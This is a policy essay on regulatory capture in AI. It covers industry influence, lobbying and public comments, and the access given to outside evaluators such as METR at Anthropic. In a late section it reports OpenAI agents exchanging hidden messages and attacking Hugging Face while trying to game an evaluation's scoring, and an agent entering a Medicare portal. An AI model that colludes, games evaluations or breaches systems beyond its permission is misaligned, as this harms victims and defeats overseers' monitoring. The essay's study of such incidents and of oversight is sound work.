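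Officials who come from industry may already share its views, without anyone having to reward them for it. For *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) sent an anonymous survey to supervisors at the two Dutch financial authorities, where about half the supervisors had come from the industry. The survey measured how strongly they identified with the financial sector, using statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with it more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation. Those who identified more with the sector also rated their own performance lower.

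A strong professional identity seemed to cancel this effect. Among supervisors who felt little attachment to their profession, the estimated indirect effect of industry experience on performance was −0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to −0.02). Among those who felt strongly attached, it was −0.01, and the interval included zero. Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend training courses and professional associations for supervisors. These would have much smaller drawbacks than refusing to hire anyone from the industry.

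The survey is weaker evidence of capture than its authors suggest, because they did not measure leniency. They asked supervisors how their boss would rate them on tasks such as completing assigned duties, and the answers correlated only weakly with formal evaluations. They also argue that cooling-off periods between jobs would do little, since identification did not fade with years at the authority. That may be true for people who come from a bank, but the survey did not cover people who leave for one, to whom cooling-off rules often apply.

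### The case for staying close

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite defended cooperation between regulators and companies. An inspector who punishes every small breach teaches a company to withhold information and contest every penalty. If she overlooks minor breaches in return for a real effort to fix the serious ones, both sides save money and the public is safer. But the same discretion and repeated contact also make capture possible, and an outsider can't easily tell a sensible concession from a corrupt one. Ayres and Braithwaite knew this risk well, and Kwak quotes their remark that a plausible reason for capture is simply that regulators want a working life without conflict.

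Ayres and Braithwaite's solution was to bring in a public-interest group as a third party. The group would have all the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiations and the same power to take the company to court. The regulator could still make concessions, but the group would see them and could object. Because a company might capture the group as well, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

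For AI, the group would need engineers who could follow the discussion, and developers would have good reasons not to share some things with it, such as model weights or working attack methods. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a consumer or environmental group can also want the agency to hide evidence, and the distortions that several groups cause may add up instead of cancelling out. For example, a group that campaigns against AI might prefer not to publicise a test showing that a model is safe. Even so, a regulator and a developer would find it much harder to hide test results together if a third party had seen them.

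Rebecca Slayton and Aaron Clark-Ginsberg give a different reason for closeness in *Beyond Regulatory Capture* (2018), a study of cybersecurity standards for the North American power grid. They argue that regulators and industry produced much of the expertise together while writing and applying the standards, whereas people usually assume that industry already has the expertise and the regulator has to borrow it. If nobody yet knows how to do something safely, a regulator that stays away will not learn how, and the industry may not either.

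This argument fits AI well, since even developers don't fully understand their models. A public laboratory that works with a company on a new test may discover a flaw that neither would have found alone. But people who design a test together will also tend to overlook what it misses, so an agency should have someone else judge whether it is good enough.

### Staff, access and informal deals in AI

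Public bodies that test AI models have recruited heavily from the companies that make them. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When these institutes began, few people had experience testing the most advanced models, and most of those people had gained that experience at a developer.

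People have also left government to influence it from outside. Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed cited Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Another interviewee said that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Companies can also pay for technical staff in government offices that have no budget for them. One former congressional staffer thought that these experts sometimes make an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because they know what would work or because they share the industry's outlook.

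None of these cases shows that an official went easy on a developer. The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door matters in AI, and some expected it to become a problem only once there were rules to interpret. None of them described regulators identifying with AI companies as bank supervisors had with banks. They worried more about status. Executives who oppose regulation tend to claim that only people who build AI understand it, and officials who cannot check for themselves are the most easily persuaded.

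The need for access to models may put more pressure on officials than their career prospects do. Because the British and American institutes rely on voluntary agreements, a developer can decide how much of an unreleased model to show them and when. Politico reported in April 2024 that several companies had not yet given the UK institute the early access that the government had announced the previous November. This gives an institute a reason to be agreeable. Even the New York Fed's supervisors, who had legal powers, thought they had to be gentle. If an official drops a question because she fears losing access to the next model, no record will show it.

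Governments can also use coercive powers on companies they are close to. In June 2026, the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and reportedly OpenAI, but the restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of intervention "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than laws or ordinary agency rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. *Law Proofing the Future* opposes most new technology laws, but similarly objects that informal enforcement is displacing open lawmaking and shielding regulators from democratic control. The objection probably deserves attention because people who disagree so much about regulation share it.

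Informality can be justified in an emergency, because officials and engineers can discuss a dangerous flaw by phone within hours, while a formal rule may take months and a public hearing could tell attackers where to look. But it left the public in the same position as Congress in Laffont and Tirole's model. People could see that officials had lifted the restrictions, but not what the officials had learned or whether they had given in to pressure. To help the public judge, the government could publish a short statement a few months later saying what prompted each restriction, what the company changed and who decided to lift the restriction. The statement could omit technical details that an attacker could use.

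## Which way does industry influence push AI policy, and how good is the evidence?

When officials settle a matter with AI companies in private, as the US government did in June 2026, outsiders have to guess what the companies wanted. Some think AI companies mainly seek weak rules or none at all, while others think the leading developers seek strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

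### Weak rules or high barriers

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues argue that the few companies behind large-scale AI are weakening public protections with the help of sympathetic governments. They say the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice, who worked with industry, diluted it with each version until human rights protections became optional. They also say the European Commission took up industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before the Act fully applied. They want policymakers to treat corporate influence as an emergency.

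Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 also feared weak rules more than strict ones. They described companies trying to shift legal duties from the firms that build general-purpose models to the firms that use them, or to raise the computation threshold so that fewer models counted as advanced. One feared that agencies would not enforce AI laws. This expert recalled that Facebook let advertisers target housing adverts by race, and said technology companies had sometimes broken such rules for ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening.

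The opposite charge became prominent in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking AI companies and the US government to slow the development of the most advanced models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied in a September 13 post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He told both men to go ahead, saying their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. If they insisted on rules first, he wrote, "we’ll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He also disputed that METR, the evaluator Amodei favours, is independent of Anthropic.

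The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, makes a more careful version of this argument. It combines Stigler's theory with Bruce Yandle's idea of "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle and the bootleggers who gained customers from them. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers, though it accepts that many advocates are sincere and that some companies may share their concerns. It thinks the resulting rules would still raise costs most for small firms. It also thinks competition gives the leading developers a motive to support such rules, since it has cut the quality-adjusted price of AI models by about 80% since 2023.

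R Street and Sacks describe different markets, which weakens their combined case. R Street says the lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. In that market, incumbents have good reason to want barriers, but two of them could not slow the frontier alone. If Sacks is right that two companies dominate, those two could slow it, but they have less to fear from rivals.

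How much a rule protects large firms depends on whom it covers. An audit that costs $10 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a startup with sales of $50 million. But an economist told Wei and colleagues that such barriers don't matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The audit would add only 1% to the cost of that run. A law that covers only companies training models on that scale would therefore do little to keep out competitors. The reporting duties in California and New York fall on the largest developers, so they put little burden on startups.

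Open-weight models are a harder case because their developers could not comply with some rules, however much they spent. A duty to monitor every downloaded copy, for example, would amount to a ban on releasing them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that such models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators could exempt open models to protect competition, but one of Wei's interviewees listed a broad open-source exemption among industry's attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act. People can therefore disagree about whether such an exemption is capture or a defence against it.

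People who allege capture may have their own stake in the outcome. Wei and colleagues question whether some of the companies and investors who allege it are sincere, since the allegation seems to serve their interests. A firm that releases open models would save money if the public came to see every safety rule as its competitors' attempt to gain an advantage.

Some critics reject both weak rules and rules that leading developers design. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

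### How could a developer show that it is sincere?

Amodei had already replied to Sacks's challenge in the essay that provoked it. He writes that regulation is the most effective way to slow development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative). One company's restraint would not stop the others. He also thinks the government should mediate or at least permit talks between developers "for antitrust reasons" (quoted in Erick Erickson's Townhall column). Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking the law.

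Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Sacks told the companies in a post to stop pretending that they needed one, but he also said that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two of them to agree not to build it. Such an agreement could raise an antitrust problem. A company can slow down alone without that risk, so the case for an exemption depends on whether slowing down alone would achieve anything.

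A sincere company could fail Sacks's test. Suppose a six-month slowdown would cost a developer $10 billion if its main rival kept going, but only $2 billion if the rival slowed too. The developer values the extra safety at $5 billion if both slow down and at $1 billion if it slows down alone. It would have a net loss of $9 billion if it acted alone and a net gain of $3 billion if a rule bound both companies. It would therefore ask for regulation while refusing to slow down first.

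A cynical company might do the same. If it put no value on safety but expected a $4 billion benefit from the rule keeping out new competitors, it would lose $10 billion by slowing down alone and gain a net $2 billion from the rule.

Officials could tell the sincere company from the cynical one by changing the proposed rule. The government could exempt small firms, or pay for their audits, so that the rule no longer kept anyone out. The sincere company would still gain $3 billion and support the rule, while the cynical one would lose $2 billion and oppose it. Real companies have mixed motives, and a sincere one might also object to an exemption if it thought small firms could build dangerous models. But officials would learn more from a company's reaction to such an amendment than from its support for regulation in general.

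Sacks's test works better for dangers that a company can remove by itself. If the worry is that a developer's own unreleased model will break out of its controls, the developer can stop running that model whatever its rivals do. Refusing to stop would be a bad sign. Passing the test would prove little, though, because a purely selfish company might also slow down. Sacks himself argues that slowing down would be good business, since companies face lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack and customers prefer reliable models.

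Officials can also compare a company's proposals with what it already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which would cost them nothing extra and force competitors to match them. A developer is more credible when it asks for a requirement it does not yet meet, or when it says the same thing in private as in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies publicly support regulation of general-purpose AI but are much less supportive in private.

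Erickson's column adds that Amodei's essay does not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits would. The omission is worth asking about, but it is weak evidence of motive, since an essay about slowing development need not cover every kind of law. Erickson also discloses that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column after he asked it to pull the evidence together, a request that can easily lead to a one-sided case.

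### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues tried to find out what companies actually do, rather than what they have a motive to do, by interviewing people who watch the policy process closely. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans from think tanks, universities and Congress, and did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The lead author showed interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

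Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews, more than any other method. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. For example, companies tell officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. One researcher thought the attention to text and image generators let police and military uses go unexamined. The former staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where officials are at the same disadvantage as a civilian debating the military about its own statistics.

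Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and industry's influence on academic research came up in 10. Nine interviews covered what Wei and colleagues call information management, which includes withholding facts and selective disclosure. One expert described companies sharing examples of responsible AI use to suggest less need for regulation.

Still, most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had. Only three interviewees discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors. One of them said developers were not yet trying to do this because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. That reason was much weaker by September 2026, when Sacks cited the revenue growth of Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence of a duopoly.

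The study is useful mainly as an early picture of methods. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted interviewees to mention things they would not have raised themselves. The counts show how many interviews covered a method, and are only weak evidence of how often it worked. At the time, no American, British or EU agency was enforcing rules written for general-purpose AI, so nobody could observe how companies behave towards an agency that enforces such rules.

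### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues looked for more recent evidence in news reports. They drew up a list of 27 "capture mechanisms", including lobbying, private meetings, exaggerated claims for a technology and disregard for existing laws. Two members of the team then read each of 100 articles and noted which mechanisms it described. Researchers had picked 25 of the articles from those they had shared with one another. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025.

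Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances. The most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). These results fit the view that industry mostly pushes for weaker rules. But the researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their figures could not show it.

The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had shared with one another, but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. Moves between government and company jobs appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. A reporter covering a summit has little reason to describe lobbying, even if it is common, so nobody can tell how common a practice is from how often it appears in the news.

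The readers also found the mechanisms hard to identify. Working separately, they chose exactly the same labels for 21 of the 100 articles and had no label in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. This made the process more careful, but another pair of readers might well have produced a different final list.

Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under the definition that Wei and colleagues use. For example, a company that ignores copyright law is breaking a rule rather than influencing one. Another label covers governments that adopt industry's framing of an issue, but an official who repeats a company's argument may be captured or may have considered the argument and found it right. The list is a good guide for investigators, but each instance needs further evidence before anyone can call it capture.

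### Can companies capture an agency with paper?

News reports rarely describe the documents companies send to regulators. When an American agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite written comments from the public and consider them before it decides. Wagner's theory of information capture, introduced earlier, explains how this apparently open process can favour industry.

A court may overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important comment, and a company that fails to raise an objection in time may lose the chance to raise it in court. Companies therefore have good reason to submit every possible objection, with all the supporting material. Agency staff have to review it all, while consumer groups with few experts fall behind or give up. Suppose a company submits 2,000 technical pages and a specialist can check five pages an hour, so that checking everything would take 400 hours.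 If the agency can spare 300 hours and a consumer group 40, some of the company's claims will go unchecked even if nobody has hidden anything.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether businesses supply more evidence than other commenters. They gathered comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. After removing very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, they had 2,664 left, 709 of them from businesses. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited and compared comments of equal length.

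| Who commented | Citations relative to business | 95% confidence interval | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | – | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil-society organisations | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |

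Businesses relied more on websites than on research, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Companies were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil-society organisations and 10 businesses, made more than half of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

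Tran and colleagues' result counts against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with citations. But it is a weak test of Wagner's theory, which is about volume, because the comparison holds length constant. In their data, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. A business that wrote twice as much as a university would therefore cite about as many sources as the university did, and the agency would have twice as much to read. They also left out every attachment after the first. Many of these were duplicates, but others were research papers and similar material, which can add a great deal to an agency's workload.

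Citations are also a poor measure of how hard a comment is to check. An official can look up a published paper, but if a developer writes that a proposed test would delay its next model by four months, there may be no source to cite, because only the developer has the figures. A comment with few citations can therefore depend heavily on information asymmetry. The business group also includes firms of every kind, so its average is weak evidence about the few frontier developers.

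Tran and colleagues go too far when they describe civil-society organisations as "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen a policymaker's options. These organisations cited several kinds of source, but the researchers did not examine how they used them, and a campaign group can cite many papers that all support the same conclusion.

### Influence outside the public record

A company that writes a thin comment may be putting its effort elsewhere. Tran and colleagues note that industry has large advantages over other groups in the media, in lobbying and in testimony to Congress. Comments also may not be the best way to change a rule. Tran and colleagues summarise Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other researchers, however, have found that comments do affect final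 rules and that businesses benefit most.

Trade associations may speak for companies that prefer to stay quiet. They cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, and Tran and colleagues suspect that firms write informally and leave the legal arguments to their associations. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two European experts thought that the largest members have the most control over them. A developer could therefore support a safety law under its own name while paying an association to fight it, so determining which way the company is pushing requires looking at both its own positions and the association's.

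Industry does most of the recorded lobbying on AI in Washington and Brussels. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry.

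These counts predate most of the laws now in dispute, and they don't distinguish lobbyists who want stricter rules from those who want none. Campaign money is better evidence of which way industry is pushing policy. Birhane and colleagues report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg backed a 2025 plan to spend tens of millions of dollars promoting "industry-friendly policies". One of Wei's interviewees said many elected officials had taken an earlier pledge by Andreessen Horowitz to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

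### Has anyone shown capture?

Money and meetings show that companies try to influence policy, but capture also requires that they succeed at the public's expense. Carpenter and Moss's strict standard first requires an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn. That is hard to give for AI because people disagree about what regulation should achieve. Wei's interviewees named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but interviewees also named innovation, privacy and economic security. Two people can agree on every fact about an open-source exemption and still disagree about whether it is capture, because one puts preventing harm first and the other competition.

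To show capture, one must also show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. The charge that leading developers want to shut out rivals does not yet meet this test, because as of September 2026 Congress had not passed the rules Amodei was asking for. Sacks was predicting capture based on motive. His prediction could still come true, for instance if Congress required a licence for every new model regardless of its size.

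People who allege that industry weakens rules can point to actual changes, such as the optional human-rights protections in the EU's Code of Practice. Another example is a law that took effect in July 2026 and, as The National Law Review reported, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Carpenter and Moss would then ask whether industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. The evidence for both is thin in the two European cases. Companies had asked for simpler rules, but the Commission also argued that the technical standards that firms needed for compliance were not ready. If companies had deliberately held up those standards, the delay would look much more like capture. One of Wei's interviewees suspected in 2024 that some companies were obstructing the standards bodies, but no other interviewee mentioned this.

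The evidence that industry as a whole pushes for weaker rules is stronger than the evidence that leading developers are building barriers against rivals. Neither charge meets Carpenter and Moss's standard on this evidence. That is little reassurance, because the standard requires proof of intent and private influence leaves few records. Both charges can also be true, since a developer might welcome costly audits for its competitors while resisting a rule that would delay its own next model.

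Researchers could learn more by comparing drafts of a law with what companies privately requested. Suppose a bill has 40 provisions and companies ask legislators to weaken 20 of them. If legislators weaken 12 of those 20 and only four of the other 20, the requests probably had some effect. But companies might have chosen provisions that legislators already doubted, so it would help if legislators had written down their doubts before meeting with the companies. Even then, someone would have to judge whether the 12 changes harmed the public or corrected mistakes.

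## Can outside evaluators supply information that developers do not shape?

Officials could judge industry's requests and safety claims better if some of their facts came from outside evaluators, which are organisations, other than the developer and the state, that test models or review safety practices. METR, the non-profit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, is a prominent example. It can ask questions that a company would prefer to avoid, and its preference gap should be smaller than a developer's because it has no model to sell.

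A developer can still influence an evaluator by paying for the work, deciding what the evaluator sees, or controlling what it publishes. The two organisations may also share people and an outlook, so that the evaluator overlooks the same things as the developer without any pressure. These oversights leave no record, unlike payments and vetoes, which appear in accounts and contracts.

Access to models is the hardest of these for outside evaluators to do without. METR's *Featured Research* labels each of its past evaluations as a partnership or as having no company involvement. Only three had no company involvement, and all three cover models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous.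 The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word.

### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access close to an employee's, making METR an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic adds that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates.

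CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment.

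Press accounts differ on the limits that apply to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA reports that METR may not see them, while UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic may remove them from METR's publications. The first version is much more restrictive, because an evaluator who has seen a model's design can take it into account even if she can't describe it.

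A few days before METR got these terms, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On October 14 METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

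Other evaluators have less freedom. CNA describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can challenge publicly | None |
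| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as at the second level | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. A company has good reason to test a new partner on something small, but the evaluator then has an incentive to soften its first review, because any expanded role depends on how the developer likes that review. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has done this. Still, Anthropic could remove the incentive by stating in advance what an evaluator has to do to earn that role.

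Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, objects that METR's team of six cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of supervisors stationed inside large banks, but Krell points out that those supervisors work in whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

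A small outside team can catch a widespread failure if it picks the records itself, but it can't give much assurance about rare ones. Suppose a developer has 2,000 records of its agents' work and 100 of them show serious misconduct. A team that reads 60 records chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If only two of the 2,000 show misconduct, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 6%.

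### What METR published and what Anthropic removed

METR had published criticism of Anthropic before it had these rights. In May 2026, METR reviewed the company's argument about the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, and reached an unfavourable verdict. Anthropic planned changes to its report, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account. METR published both versions and explained how they differed.

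Most of METR's earlier agreements gave developers more power over the result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with four companies early in 2026. The final report did not need their approval, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. Readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked the findings. Companies could also redact their private information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant.

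A developer can have formal control over an outside review without interfering in it. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the researchers say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. However, they had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and a company may have little reason to use a veto when the evaluator has seen only what the company wrote.

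Three weeks after announcing the new arrangement, METR published two results of a much deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which Anthropic had supplied extensive private data. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises these findings. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

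In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check the finding that matters most for what happens next.

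The redactions may well have been justified. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI speed up research, publishing the details would help its competitors do the same and make the danger worse. But this means the case for redaction gets stronger as the evidence of acceleration gets more convincing, so a narrow rule about trade secrets can remove much of the argument from this kind of assessment.

The public then has to trust METR's judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another team might have interpreted the evidence differently. In the formal model, a verdict without its evidence is cheap talk, though METR has a smaller preference gap than the developer.

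Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, warned in September that talk of auditing is premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra 2026). An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false. She thinks researchers can't develop such standards unless they see the evidence behind evaluators' conclusions.

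These two publications are fairly good evidence that METR can disagree with Anthropic in public, but weaker evidence that it could publish any finding. A finding that AI is speeding up research supports Amodei's case for slowing frontier AI development, and may also impress investors. Publishing a finding that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules and concealed it would be a harder test.

### Money, friends and shared worries

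METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments and says it takes no donations from developers' staff. It reports in its *Updates* that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. With that much money from other sources, it could probably afford to lose any one developer's goodwill, at least financially.

METR does receive access to models and free tokens from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Tokens are the units of text by which developers normally charge for using their models. METR uses the access and tokens for engineering and research as well as for evaluations. The tokens save it money, but it could pay for them with donations instead. Only Anthropic can provide access to an unreleased Claude model, so the threat of losing access is more serious than the loss of the tokens.

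Sacks's doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic could also rest on personal connections. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 in grants recommended by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's co-chief executive at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister.

The grants are weak evidence that METR's findings are biased. They went to a different organisation, most of whose research was unrelated to evaluating Anthropic, and METR became independent in 2023. METR's rule against payments and staff donations addresses the charge that developers buy its conclusions, but not the charge that METR and Anthropic think alike, because people can share a view of the world without exchanging money.

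Any such bias need not favour Anthropic's products. METR and many Anthropic staff worry a great deal about humans losing control of AI. An evaluator with that outlook might look hard for evidence of this danger and read an ambiguous result as alarming, which presumably worries someone like Sacks. It might also neglect harms that interest neither it nor Anthropic. The remedy is to use evaluators with different outlooks. Anthropic partly does this, since its list includes the consultancy Accenture as well as METR and SecureBio, though a consultancy may hope for further business from the company it evaluates.

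In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says it piloted informal procedures with developers, without formal arrangements or guaranteed access. Politicians or journalists who treated that work as an audit gave the companies more credit than METR did.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI let researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident.

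In an investigation published on August 26, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

Hugging Face could not have learned most of this from its own systems. A victim can see what an intruder did to its servers, but not how many agents took part or what they wrote to each other beforehand. The findings also affect what a regulator should do. An official might respond to one misbehaving agent by asking for better monitoring of single agents, but that monitoring would miss a plan that hundreds of agents had made together.

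OpenAI published its own report on the same day, so the public record doesn't show how much of this would have come out without METR. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the inquiry, credits METR with revealing the scale of the incident. The investigation depended on records that OpenAI agreed to share, and METR itself called it brief.

The inquiry also began after the incident was already public. OpenAI had a strong reason to open its records, because Hugging Face had disclosed the incident and people would otherwise have assumed the worst. It had no such reason to open its records on the Australian Medicare portal, which its agent had entered in June without anybody noticing. Outsiders brought in after a public incident can explain it well, but only a team with standing access could find one that the company has missed or kept quiet about.

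### OpenAI's dismissals and its contracts

At the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but never said what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang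 said remaining staff learned from the firings that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers described in their public letter. They also said the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and declined to discuss the details. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement.

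Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is private and both sides have reasons to present it favourably. A company must be able to dismiss staff who leak its secrets, and an evaluator that improperly received those secrets would make developers warier of other evaluators. Developers already have some reason for caution. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

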